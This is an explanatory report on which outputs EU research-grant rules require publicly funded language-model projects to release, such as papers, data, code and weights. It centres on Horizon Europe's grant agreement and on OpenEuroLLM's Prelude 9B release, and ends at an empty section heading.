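# EU open-science rules and publicly funded European language models

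## What EU research grants require to be made public

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. It funds joint projects by universities, research institutes and companies, mostly through grants awarded in open competitions. The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025), a handbook for applicants, gives the budget as around €95.5 billion. By the end of 2025 the EU had awarded €52.8 billion of this in 19,456 grants, according to the Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026). The average grant was €2.7 million, with six participants. Organisations that sign a grant agreement, known as beneficiaries, own what they produce but must share some of it with the public.

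The EU also funds language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The OpenEuroLLM project, whose first model is Prelude 9B, gets part of its funding from the Digital Europe Programme, which is legally separate from Horizon Europe and has its own conditions. What developers must release as a condition of public funding therefore depends on which programme funded the model.

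A project that trains a language model produces papers, training data, code to clean the data and run the training, and the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever has them can run and adapt it. The project also produces logs of each training run and scores from evaluating the model. Horizon Europe's requirements to make these outputs public are strict for papers, conditional for data, and much weaker for code and weights.

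### From regulation to contract

The legal basis for these requirements is *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Article 14 commits the Horizon Europe programme to encouraging open science, meaning cooperative work and the spread of knowledge. The programme must ensure open access to scientific publications, and to research data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Article 39, on exploitation and dissemination, requires beneficiaries to provide both kinds of access, but leaves the detailed terms to the grant agreement.

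That agreement is a contract between the EU and the beneficiaries, and its terms are the ones a research team must follow. The standard version is the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model grant agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. The open-science duties are in Annex 5, to which Article 17.4 refers. The rest of Article 17 is mostly about publicity, and requires beneficiaries to promote the project, show the European flag and print a disclaimer.

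Some families of grants have their own version of Annex 5. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), an EU body that funds innovation partnerships, uses one, but its *Annex 5 Specific Rules* (2022) contains the same open-science duties as the general agreement, apart from small drafting differences. This is to be expected because Article 42 of the European Union's regulation allows special provisions on ownership and licensing for certain types of grant, provided they do not change the open-access obligations.

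Guidance ranks below the contract. The European Commission's *AGA — Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) comments on the contract, and the Programme Guide helps applicants write proposals. *Open Science and Research Data Management* ranks the documents the same way, with the model agreement containing the legally binding obligations and the annotated version explaining them. Call conditions, the extra requirements that the EU sets for one funding competition, are also binding because Annex 5 requires beneficiaries to comply with any additional open-science duties in their call.

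This ranking matters where the texts differ, as they do on validation. In its guide, the European Commission lists access to the results others need to check a publication's conclusions as mandatory for all beneficiaries. Under Annex 5, beneficiaries must give this access only if the call conditions require it, and only as far as their legitimate interests allow. A project team should go by the contract and the call. This affects language models in practice because checking a paper about a model may well require access to the model.

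### Publications

The open-access requirement for papers has almost no exceptions. When grant beneficiaries publish a peer-reviewed article about their results, they must place a machine-readable copy in a trusted repository, an online archive that preserves research, no later than the day of publication. The copy can be the published version or the final manuscript that the journal accepted. Readers must get free access immediately. According to *Horizon Europe*, Masaryk University's advice page for researchers, this rules out an embargo, the waiting period that some publishers impose before a free copy may appear.

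The licence must be CC BY or one with equivalent rights. CC BY is the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell a work as long as they credit the author. For monographs and other long texts, the licence may exclude commercial use and adapted versions. Authors must keep enough of their rights to meet these terms, so they cannot transfer all of them to a publisher. The grant covers publication fees only in venues that are fully open access.

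Alongside the paper, beneficiaries must give information about any data, software or other tools that a reader would need to validate its conclusions. Annex 5 only requires them to describe these things. *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a question-and-answer page from the European Research Executive Agency, which manages part of the programme, says researchers should deposit them. That is good practice, but the general contract does not require it.

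The publication clause has no exception for commercial interests or security. REA explains that researchers need not write up their results for publication, but if they do, the publication should be open access. Beneficiaries also have a looser duty to disseminate results "as soon as feasible" in a publicly available format, subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. They must first give their partners at least 15 days' notice, unless the partners have all agreed otherwise. A partner that can show the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests can block it until the others take steps to protect those interests.

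The duty covers only peer-reviewed publications. This leaves a gap for AI research in particular, because much work on language models first appears as an unreviewed preprint or company-style technical report. The European Commission recommends preprints but does not require them. If a consortium describes its model only in an unreviewed report, the publication duty does not apply, though such reports are usually free to read.

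### Research data

The data requirement covers more material than the publication requirement but allows more exceptions. It applies to digital research data that the project generates, whether or not a paper uses them. REA defines research data as facts or numbers collected as a basis for reasoning, discussion or calculation. Training logs and evaluation scores fit this definition.

These rules are harder to apply to a training corpus because most of its text existed before the project began. The team generates only the selection, the cleaning and any labels. The European Commission's guide extends data management to projects that reuse existing data, but Annex 5 requires projects to deposit and open only the data they generate. A beneficiary also cannot put someone else's newspaper article under an open licence. A project may therefore be able to release its filtering decisions and its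 own annotations but have no right to release the underlying text.

For the data within its scope, the European Commission's model agreement sets out a sequence:

- Write a data management plan, the document in which a project explains how it will handle its data, and update it regularly.
- Deposit the data in a trusted repository as soon as possible, within the deadlines in the plan.
- Open the deposited data to everyone under CC BY, or under CC0, by which the owner waives all rights, or on equivalent terms, unless a ground for closure applies.
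- Give information about any other outputs or tools that people need to reuse or validate the data.

The contract sets no month for the first data management plan, but in practice it is due within six months of the project's start, according to Masaryk University and *Horizon Europe*, an advice page from Freie Universität Berlin. Beneficiaries largely set the later deadlines themselves, because they write the plan that contains them. Unlike publications, data can be placed under embargo, and beneficiaries must record any embargo when they deposit a dataset.

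Beneficiaries can keep data closed on broad grounds. Article 39 of the European Union's regulation makes open data the general rule but allows exceptions for beneficiaries' legitimate interests, including commercial exploitation, and for other constraints. These include data protection rules, privacy, confidentiality, trade secrets, the Union's competitive interests, security rules and intellectual property rights. Annex 5 lets a beneficiary keep data closed if openness would go against its legitimate interests, "including regarding commercial exploitation", or against any other constraint, in particular the EU's competitive interests or the beneficiary's other obligations under the agreement. Both lists give only examples, so a project can rely on a reason that appears in neither.

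Two of these grounds matter most for a language model. The first is the beneficiary's own interests, so a company that plans to sell a product built on a dataset can cite that plan. The second is the EU's competitive interests, which could in principle justify keeping a valuable dataset from foreign competitors. The regulation doesn't define those interests, so this ground can be argued either way.

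A beneficiary that withholds some or all of its data must justify this in the data management plan. Annex 5 does not require it to ask permission first and sets no threshold for how serious the commercial interest must be. A company that wants to stop a partner's release has to show significant harm, but to withhold its own data, it only has to explain that openness would be against its legitimate interests. In the contract, "as closed as necessary" is therefore closer to a duty to explain than to a strict test of necessity.

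The Commission's services regard open publication as compatible with commercial use. For patents, REA advises beneficiaries to decide first whether to seek protection and, if they do, to keep the invention secret until they have filed the application, after which they can publish openly.

### FAIR data and open data

Beneficiaries must manage all their research data, including closed datasets, in line with the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). These principles concern whether people and machines can locate a dataset, understand it and learn on what terms they may use it. A dataset can therefore be FAIR without being open, meaning available to anyone for free.

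Suppose a project records patients talking to a medical chatbot. The transcripts contain personal data, so the team cannot make them public. It can still deposit them in a trusted repository under a permanent identifier, in a standard file format, with a public description of what they contain, who collected them and how a qualified researcher may apply for access. The transcripts are then FAIR, even though access is restricted. Data can also be open without being FAIR. For example, anyone can download a compressed file from a personal web page, but the file is of little use if it has no licence and no explanation of its columns.

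Even when the data stay closed, beneficiaries must normally release the public description, or metadata, under CC0. The metadata must include the authors, the date of deposit, the licensing terms and the grant number. This lets outsiders at least see that a dataset exists and ask for it. Beneficiaries may withhold metadata to the extent that releasing them would damage a legitimate interest.

The Horizon Europe version of the planning template on DMPTuuli, an online service for writing such plans, includes guidance on considering how the same principles might apply to research outputs other than data. This guidance invites a language model project to describe its plans for its code and weights, but does not require it to release them.

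### Scoring, checks and results

The EU also encourages open science before it signs a grant contract. Evaluators consider it when they score a proposal's scientific excellence and quality of implementation. According to the European Commission's guide, applicants get a lower score if they fail to explain how they will meet the mandatory duties, and a higher one if they clearly explain how they will adopt recommended practices. These include preprints, open peer review, the involvement of citizens, and open release of software and models. Evaluators for the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists' frontier research, do not score open science.

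The incentive has some force because competition is stiff, and a slightly better score can decide whether a proposal is funded. The European Commission reports that only 14% of eligible proposals won funding in 2021 to 2025, and that about 70% of those that passed the quality threshold were not funded. It is less certain how much weight open science carries in the newest calls, because the Commission has shortened the proposal form and now asks for less information in advance on several policy-related aspects.

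A promise made to win points can also become binding. The project description is Annex 1 of the grant agreement, and beneficiaries agree to carry out the project in accordance with the whole agreement. If a consortium states in that annex that it will release a dataset or a model, it will have difficulty arguing later that release was only a recommendation.

After the grant agreement is signed, the granting authority checks compliance mainly through reporting. Beneficiaries record their progress and outputs in the EU's online portal and file periodic reports to claim payments. They must usually submit a data management plan too. The authority can also carry out reviews and audits. If a beneficiary breaches Article 17 or its open-science rules, the authority may reduce the grant or take other measures, such as suspending payments, but a missing dataset carries no automatic penalty. Under the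 European Commission's model agreement, approval of a periodic report does not imply that its contents are complete or correct, so approval does not establish that a project met the openness requirements.

The latest official figure, from January 2026 data in the European Commission's annual report, is that beneficiaries had made 80.8% of Horizon Europe research outputs available in open access. This is a poor measure of compliance because it combines publications, datasets and software, and the report gives no separate rate for data. Every peer-reviewed publication should be open, but a dataset may be lawfully closed, and software carries no general duty of openness. The remaining fifth could therefore be mostly breaches or mostly permitted choices. The figure also relies mainly on what projects themselves report, and it is early. Only 14% of projects had closed by then, and 40% had completed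 at least one periodic report.

O'Sullivan (2021), in *New report confirms positive momentum for EU open science*, described a study for the Commission that found an average open-access rate of 83% for publications under Horizon 2020, the previous programme. For all research, regardless of funder, the rate was 66.5% in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research boosts open access but scientific impact declines over 13 years*. The years and methods differ, but EU-funded papers seem to be open more often than most. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for data, where beneficiaries have far more discretion.

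## Whether the rules cover model weights

Horizon Europe's general terms do not require a project to release the weights of a model it trains. The grant agreement treats a trained model as a "research output", but its open-access duties cover only peer-reviewed publications and research data. Weights are arguably data, though most of the text supports the opposite reading. Under other duties, projects must give outsiders information about a model and, in some cases, access to it. Funders can ask for much more in an individual call, as they did in the one behind OpenEuroLLM.

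### What counts as a research output

In EIT's copy of the grant agreement, Annex 5 defines research outputs to include publications, data and other "engineered results and processes such as software". Its other examples include models, algorithms, workflows and electronic notebooks. The annex defines open access as free online access to research outputs, but requires it only for publications and "digital research data generated in the action". Outside a public emergency, the general terms don't extend that requirement to the other listed outputs.

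Official guidance has consistently recommended open access to models without requiring it. A 2022 quick guide from REA lists open access to software and models under recommended practices. The May 2025 version of the European Commission's guide describes it as "not required but strongly recommended". England, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon Europe Open Science requirements in practice*, call it best practice unless legitimate interests or constraints apply. Tsoukala is an open-science policy officer at the Commission, so their slides are probably close to the official view. They also point out that a paper's CC BY licence covers only its words and figures, and that its authors can license the model differently.

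A trained neural network is a research output under the 2021 contract, whether or not the drafters had one in mind when they listed "models". The words "such as" make the list illustrative, and a trained network is an engineered result on any ordinary reading. "Models" may not have meant neural networks, since the word could equally refer to climate models or the equations of an epidemic. The Commission's guide includes "simulations" in a similar list, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of scientific models in general.

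### The argument that weights are data

Weights could be read as research data. They are numbers in a digital file, and the project generates them. Annex 5 does not define research data, and REA's definition is wide enough to include numbers that serve as a basis for calculation. Statisticians routinely publish the coefficients they estimate in a regression, and a language model's weights are also estimated coefficients, though there are billions of them. Researchers who study how networks work also use weights as raw material. A supporter of this reading could add that "models" in the definition means the design of a network, so the learned numbers would still count as data.

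The main obstacle to treating model weights as data is the structure of the contract. Its definition of research outputs names data and models separately. If every digital file that a project generates were data, the definition would not need to list software, workflows and electronic notebooks as well. The data clause also requires beneficiaries to give information about any research output needed to reuse or validate the data, which makes sense only if some outputs are not data. REA's definition of data refers to facts or numbers that someone has collected, which fits measurements better than weights computed by a training algorithm.

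The Commission came close to answering the question in a 2024 Horizon Europe topic, the description of one subject on which applicants could bid. The text is reproduced in *Advancing Large AI Models* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In it, the Commission asks for open access to research outputs, including training datasets, software tools, model architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), and model weights. Listing weights separately from datasets and architecture counts against the idea that they are simply data. The list is not a legal definition, but it shows how the Commission's staff divide up a model's components.

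The better reading is that weights are not research data under the general terms. On that reading, a consortium can keep them without giving a reason. If weights were research data, a beneficiary could still withhold them under the exception for commercial exploitation, which applies to any dataset. But the consortium would have to cover them in its data management plan, deposit them in a trusted repository, publish metadata and justify any closure in writing. It would also have to decide what to do with the checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the weights that developers save during training.

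### Duties that do reach a model

The duty to describe whatever readers need to validate a paper or reuse data applies to models too, so a consortium that withholds its model must still describe it. The consortium could meet this duty while refusing every request for the weights. England and colleagues recommend a detailed description that covers the version, the parameters, any dependence on commercial products and how to get access. For a language model, this would mean at least naming the exact version behind the reported scores and the software that runs it.

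Some universities teach a stricter version. The University of Bordeaux's course page *Horizon Europe Requirements* tells researchers to include everything needed for validation in the paper or make it accessible, and mentions code and software versions. This is sensible advice for making work reproducible, but Annex 5 requires only information about what is needed for validation.

The separate clause on access for validation goes further, but it applies only where the call conditions impose it. It covers "data or other results", and a model is a result, so the clause can cover weights. The access can be digital or physical and does not have to be public. For restricted data, England and colleagues suggest agreements with confidentiality provisions, and a company could offer its weights to a reviewer on the same basis. Annex 5 doesn't say what digital access to a model involves. A hosted version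 that reviewers can query may be enough to check a paper that reports only benchmark scores, but a paper about the model's internal workings would be very hard to check without the weights.

The Commission's guide presents this access duty as general, which may be compatible with Annex 5. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) contain the common conditions for calls in the main work programme, so any duty placed there binds the winners of all those calls unless their topic departs from it. The guide exempts European Research Council (ERC) grants, which fits this explanation because the ERC has a separate work programme. A consortium should therefore check both Annex G of the General Annexes, on the legal set-up of grant agreements, and the specific conditions of its topic.

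The strongest duty applies in a public emergency, and only where the call conditions provide for it. If the granting authority asks, beneficiaries must immediately deposit any research output and make it open under CC BY, CC0 or an equivalent licence. This covers models whether or not they count as data. Beneficiaries can refuse open access if it would go against their legitimate interests, but they must then license the output on fair and reasonable terms to organisations that need it to address the emergency and commit to using it quickly and widely. The duty lasts until four years after the project ends. In a pandemic, for example, the EU could use this clause to obtain a model that extracts findings from medical papers. ERC grants are also exempt from this clause.

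Even when a consortium keeps a model's weights from the public, its partners must give each other free access to the results they need for their own tasks in the project. EU institutions can also use the results free of charge to develop, implement and monitor policy, provided the use is non-commercial and non-competitive. The Commission could therefore ask to use an unreleased model for policy work, but this would not give outside researchers or companies any rights.

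### A worked example

Suppose three universities and a company win a Horizon Europe grant, train a 9-billion-parameter model and publish a peer-reviewed paper about it. The call has no special open-science conditions, and no emergency occurs. The table shows what the general terms would require.

| Output | What the consortium must do | What it may keep closed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Make it open on the day of publication, normally under CC BY | Nothing |
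| Text in the corpus that others wrote | Cover it in the data management plan | All of it, because the project did not generate the text and may have no right to share it |
| Labels and filtering decisions that the project made | Deposit them, and open them by default | Any part for which it can cite a ground such as privacy or commercial plans |
| Code | Describe it if readers need it to validate the paper or reuse the data | The code itself, without giving a reason |
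| Weights | Describe them on the same terms as the code | The weights themselves, without giving a reason |
| Training logs | Deposit them, and open them by default | Any part for which it can cite a ground, such as a trade secret |
| Evaluation scores | Deposit them, and open them by default | Little of what the paper already reports |

The consortium has a stronger duty to publish its training logs than its model, which is odd because the model is the more useful output. The logs are research data because they record measurements, such as how the error fell during training. Under the general terms, the consortium can decide whether to release the model.

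The weights are small enough to share. At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The raw training corpus could be far larger and is much harder to clear legally.

Of all the outputs, the scores are the hardest to justify keeping closed. Under the Commission's guide, beneficiaries should deposit the data behind a publication by the day it appears. The consortium could hardly claim that the averages in its paper are confidential, but it might have a good reason to withhold the model's answers to individual questions, for instance if they reproduce a test that its owner keeps private. Readers could then see the scores but could not rerun the tests without the weights. The validation clause is meant for this situation. If it applied, the company would have to arrange some form of access or show that its legitimate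 interests prevented it.

The partners might also disagree about release, for example if the universities want to publish the weights and the company wants to sell a service based on them. If they own the model jointly, the company can object that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. The partners would do well to settle this in their consortium agreement before training starts, since the grant agreement has no general rule for it.

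### How a call can ask for more

The starting point for the weights would have been different if the same consortium had won its grant under the 2024 topic on large AI models. Applicants under that topic were asked to provide open access to weights, datasets and software "unless a legitimate interest or constraint applies", and were encouraged to use open-source licences. This is close to how the general terms treat data, which is also open by default, with similar grounds for an exception.

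The legal force of that request is less clear. It used the word "should" and appeared in the description of what proposals ought to contain. Under the current General Annexes, the Commission states any additional conditions explicitly under the topic's specific conditions. A sentence elsewhere in the text has less legal force, but it still matters because evaluators judge proposals against the topic, and a promise an applicant makes to win funding can become binding.

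To make the release of model weights compulsory, the Commission would need to write that requirement into the specific conditions. It can do this for a single call without rewriting the general contract.

### The call behind OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM's legal position is different because its EU grant comes from a Digital Europe Programme call, under topic DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-FINETUNE. DevelopmentAid's grant listing, *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024), gives the contract type as a Digital Europe action grant. The Horizon Europe rules on publications and data therefore do not govern that grant, though a partner may still have to follow them for work under a separate Horizon Europe grant.

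The European Commission's call document, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), set aside €25 million of the call's €54 million for scaling up an existing European foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, to cover all the official EU languages. The grant pays half of eligible costs, or 75% for small and medium-sized enterprises, so the partners must find the rest elsewhere.

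The call's openness requirements went well beyond Horizon Europe's general terms. The initiative was to release the model "under an open licence" and make all relevant components available. The expected deliverables include the weights, the algorithms and anonymised training datasets. Unlike the 2024 Horizon Europe topic, the call text has no exception for legitimate interests, and it doesn't limit the training datasets to data that the project generated. The datasets could be the hardest deliverable for the consortium to provide in full, because anonymisation addresses personal data but not copyright, which the call text doesn't mention.

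The same passage contains a restriction that is hard to reconcile with an open licence. To address security concerns, a European entity that no third country controls would license the model and its components "to European actors meeting the necessary conditions". An open-source licence, in the usual sense, lets anyone in the world use and adapt the work, so a model available only to approved European organisations would not be open in that sense.

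The passage can be read as guaranteeing access for Europeans without stopping the consortium from offering the model to others. The stated aim of wide adoption by public and private users supports that reading. But the call also restricts transfers and licensing for security reasons, and requires that the results first be exploited in eligible countries. A comparable limit in Horizon Europe's Annex 5 bars beneficiaries from licensing results to third parties in ineligible countries without prior approval. If the Digital Europe contract works the same way, a licence open to the whole world might need the granting authority's consent. The call is clearly meant to give European users the weights, but it is unclear whether users elsewhere should get them too.

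The Commission amended the call document on 21 May 2024, eight days before the deadline. Ideal-ist's copy of the official topic page, *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, includes the notice, which describes a minor update to pages 15 and 25 that does not change the topic conditions, the eligibility rules or the evaluation criteria. In the original document, the licensing passage is on page 14. The list of deliverables is on page 15, but a July 2025 version of the topic page still promised datasets, algorithms and weights. The amendment therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the commitment to openness or removed the restriction to European actors.

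These promises also bind the consortium differently from Horizon Europe's open-science duties. The call document states that there are no additional dissemination obligations, and its summary of contract terms has no heading for open science. The commitment to release comes from the topic's objectives and deliverables. Evaluators scored proposals on how well they matched those objectives and would achieve the expected outcomes. The winners' deliverables then went into Annex 1 of their grant agreement. What OpenEuroLLM must release therefore depends on how its Annex 1 describes the model, the datasets and the licence.

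## The case for releasing everything, and what has been released

Supporters of full release want publicly funded projects to publish everything others need to use, check and rebuild a model: the weights, training data, code and training records. They include the OpenEuroLLM consortium, the open-source groups that work with it and, in its publicity for the project, the European Commission. Some of the benefits they claim require only open weights, while others also require open data and code. OpenEuroLLM's first model, Prelude 9B, is the main test of whether a publicly funded project can release all these materials.

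### Arguments for open weights

The simplest argument is that the public has already paid for the model, so people shouldn't have to pay again or ask permission to use it. The same argument is made for open access to scientific papers. It is weaker when companies pay part of the cost, since they may have joined to sell the results.

The consortium puts more weight on digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to build, run and control key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In *Strategic access to EuroHPC resources granted to OpenEuroLLM*, OpenEuroLLM (2025) argued that open models let countries and companies adapt a model to their needs while staying in control of it. A hospital, for example, could run the model on its own computers and train it further on its own records without the records leaving the building, and no supplier could raise the price or cut off access. The partners'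 launch statement, LUMI's *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*, also said open models would help European companies compete and public bodies improve their services. In Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, the Commission says open models and data will let small firms adopt AI cost-effectively.

Small languages are another reason. Yasser Jadidi of Aleph Alpha, a German company in the consortium, told Meyer (2025), in *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*, that most developers concentrate on English because most available text is in English. Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI, who co-led the project, called this primarily a commercial question of whether a company in Finland or Albania can build a service on a model that handles the local language well. There is some evidence that European developers can do better. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis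 and colleagues, 2026) reports lower error rates in small languages for a Latvian model.

A Chinese or American model with freely downloadable weights offers all these benefits except the languages. The hospital could run Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba just as privately on its own computers. The case for paying for a European model therefore depends on how well it handles European languages and on what is released with the weights.

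### Arguments for open data and code

Outsiders can use the data and code to find out what a model learned from. A company can check where the text came from and whether anyone might claim rights in it. Researchers can check whether test questions appeared in the training data, which would inflate the scores. Jan Hajič, the computational linguist at Charles University in Prague who coordinates OpenEuroLLM, told Meyer that this transparency will be essential for high-risk uses, for which the EU's AI Act requires extensive reporting.

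Open data and code also help others build a successor. Someone who has only a model's weights, as with Qwen, can adapt the model but depends on the original developer for the next one. A fully open model largely removes that dependence, although training a new one still takes a supercomputer.

Sharing data can also save public money. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, noted that language projects on Europe's shared supercomputers each download and store much the same text. They put five common datasets, about 110 terabytes compressed, on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, where every user can read them.

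Open-source supporters disagree about whether developers must release training data for a model to count as open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not require training data in its definition of open-source AI, because developers often use text that they cannot redistribute. Others want the datasets too, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap* (2025). The OpenEuroLLM consortium takes this stricter position on its home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, which defines "truly open" to include data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

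### The OpenEuroLLM project

OpenEuroLLM started on 1 February 2025 and runs until 2028. Charles University coordinates its 20 partners. The project is co-led by AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. The other partners include the universities of Oslo and Turku, the French company LightOn, and several centres that host supercomputers for EuroHPC, the joint European supercomputing body. Most of the partners had worked together on High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), a €6 million project that collected much of the multilingual web text OpenEuroLLM uses.

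OpenEuroLLM's stated budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.65 million, or about 55%. TNW (2025) reported a higher total of €52 million. The public pays more than the EU grant. Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, acknowledged that national agencies also fund some partners. Most of the budget covers staff, while EuroHPC provides the computing time. In December 2025 the consortium announced that EuroHPC had granted it more than 10 million hours on four supercomputers' GPUs (the main chips used to train AI), enough to keep 1,024 GPUs running for over a year. The argument for releasing everything because the public has paid is therefore strong in this case.

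### What came with Prelude 9B

The OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude 9B at the start of December 2026. It is a base model, so it continues a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The consortium's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, says the model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 1,024 GPUs on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy.

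The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, inside or outside Europe, use, change and sell the model. The consortium chose worldwide release despite the passage in its call about licensing to European actors. Two items were still missing at launch.

| Item | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Released |
| Checkpoints from during training | Released |
| Data for the main training phase, about 8 trillion tokens | Released |
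| Data for the final training phase, about 2 trillion tokens | Pending |
| Code, settings and training logs | Released |
| Evaluation scores | Released |
| Instruction-tuned version | Pending, promised within weeks |

Prelude is not quite a fully open model yet, because OpenEuroLLM has not released the data for the last fifth of the run, when developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the model before and after this phase but cannot yet reconstruct the whole run. OpenEuroLLM says it is still packing the data, which suggests the delay is practical rather than legal.

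The released checkpoints are already useful for research. If a laboratory finds that Prelude often gets Norwegian names wrong, it can test earlier checkpoints on the same text, see when the mistake first appeared and look up the training settings at that point. Most developers of open-weight models release only the finished weights, so outsiders cannot trace their models' mistakes this way.

The mix of languages fits the project's aims less well. About 80% of the tokens were English, mathematics or code. That left around 2 trillion for 34 other languages, an average of roughly 60 billion each. Each of the small models in OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) was trained on 100 billion tokens of a single language. A multilingual model can apply some of what it learns in English to other languages, but the consortium warns that Prelude works best in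 languages with plenty of text.

Prelude's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was made for European languages. In a test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, it produced 2.12 tokens per word, compared with 2.31 for the consortium's smaller version. Processing a text takes less computation when it has fewer tokens. The tradeoff is a bigger vocabulary, which takes up about 2.1 billion of the model's 9.1 billion weights, according to OpenEuroLLM's published settings on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

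The release was late. In February 2025 Hajič expected the first models by mid-2026. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, set out plans for an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. In July Prelude was still training, although the consortium had already put checkpoints online. OpenEuroLLM's project page, *Prelude 9B*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model only as "in its opening bars" and gives no release date. If that model used as many tokens as Prelude, it would need about three and a half times as much computation. In March Hajič called securing more computing time for the final models a significant challenge.

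### Copyright in the training data

Training data is the hardest part of a model to release because other people own most of it. EU copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Research organisations may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, and others may do the same unless the owner has opted out. These exceptions don't give a developer the right to publish the copies.

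Hajič told TechCrunch when the project began that the consortium wanted everything to be open, but that it could lawfully train on some text that it could not redistribute and might only store for later inspection. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* promises "fully open data, code, and weights", whereas Hajič's 2025 slides promise "fully inspectable data", which is weaker because an auditor can inspect a text that nobody else may copy.

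For Prelude, OpenEuroLLM mostly drew on datasets that others had already published, such as DCLM and Nemotron-CC for English web text and HPLT for other languages. Reusing them makes release easier but does not settle the copyright question, because the consortium's Apache 2.0 licence can cover only its own work on the text. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues said in their catalogue that listing a dataset is not a judgement on its legal suitability. Personal data is also a difficulty. Hajič told Meyer that the team deletes people's names automatically but may miss some.

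One answer is to train only on text that is free to share. For *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) assembled 211 billion tokens from openly licensed and public-domain text, government documents, and synthetic text generated by openly licensed models. OpenEuroLLM paid for part of the work. To test the dataset, they trained models that differed only in their training data. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the MixtureVitae model had a higher average score across ten standard tests than models trained on other permissively licensed datasets. It also overtook the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of filtered web pages, and came close to the one trained on DCLM, another web dataset. On school mathematics problems it scored 53%, against 6% for the best permissive rival and 2% or 3% for the models trained on web datasets.

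These results show that a developer can train a good small model without scraping the web indiscriminately, but not that permissive text is as good as web text. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material in a shorter run, the mathematics score fell from 47% to 3%. Much of that material is synthetic, and a web dataset with the same additions might have done just as well. MixtureVitae is also so small that a run as long as Prelude's would have to repeat it about 47 times. Nguyen and colleagues justify including some government works by fair use, an American doctrine with no general equivalent in EU law.

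OpenEuroLLM does not list MixtureVitae among Prelude's sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes another collection intended to avoid copyright problems, but a model trained on it scored only 2% in mathematics in the MixtureVitae experiment. For now, a European developer cannot have both trillions of tokens and clear rights to all of them.

### How the models perform

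On multilingual tests, OpenEuroLLM found Prelude consistently among the strongest of the open models it compared. In English, Prelude was broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, from the consortium's charts, that Prelude's German average was higher than those of three fully open models, EuroLLM 1.5 9B, the Swiss Apertus 8B and the American Olmo 3 7B, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B was clearly ahead in German, but its average across all languages was about the same as Prelude's. The German comparison is less certain than the English one because the consortium did not specifically check whether the German test questions had appeared in the training data.

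EuroLLM-22B, a separate model released by a smaller group in February 2026, is a useful comparison because Horizon Europe helped pay for it. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also credits the European Research Council, Portugal's recovery plan and computing time from EuroHPC. The group released the base model, an instruction-tuned version, its multilingual web data (EuroWeb), its instruction data (EuroBlocks) and the code for training and evaluation. The improved 9-billion-parameter model released alongside it has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to its model card. Horizon Europe's general terms did not require the group to release any weights, although the group's project description may have promised them. The group's list of releases is shorter than OpenEuroLLM's and includes no training logs or intermediate checkpoints.

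The table gives scores for EuroLLM-22B and similar models in the EU's 24 official languages, from the same report. Higher is better.

| Model | Type | General knowledge (MMMLU) | Mathematics (MGSM) | Translation (FLORES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Fully open, European | 65.6 | 77.8 | 88.9 |
| Apertus-70B | Fully open, Swiss | 61.7 | 73.6 | 85.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Fully open, American | 68.2 | 88.8 | 80.1 |
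| Mistral-3.2-24B | Open-weight, French | 76.0 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open-weight, American | 75.8 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Open-weight, Chinese | 79.9 | 92.0 | 86.0 |

EuroLLM-22B does best in translation, where it matches or beats every other model in the table. In knowledge and mathematics, it is well behind the open-weight models and somewhat behind OLMo. This supports a narrow version of the small-languages argument, that a modest European project can compete on language but not yet on knowledge or reasoning.

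### Objections about scale and dependence

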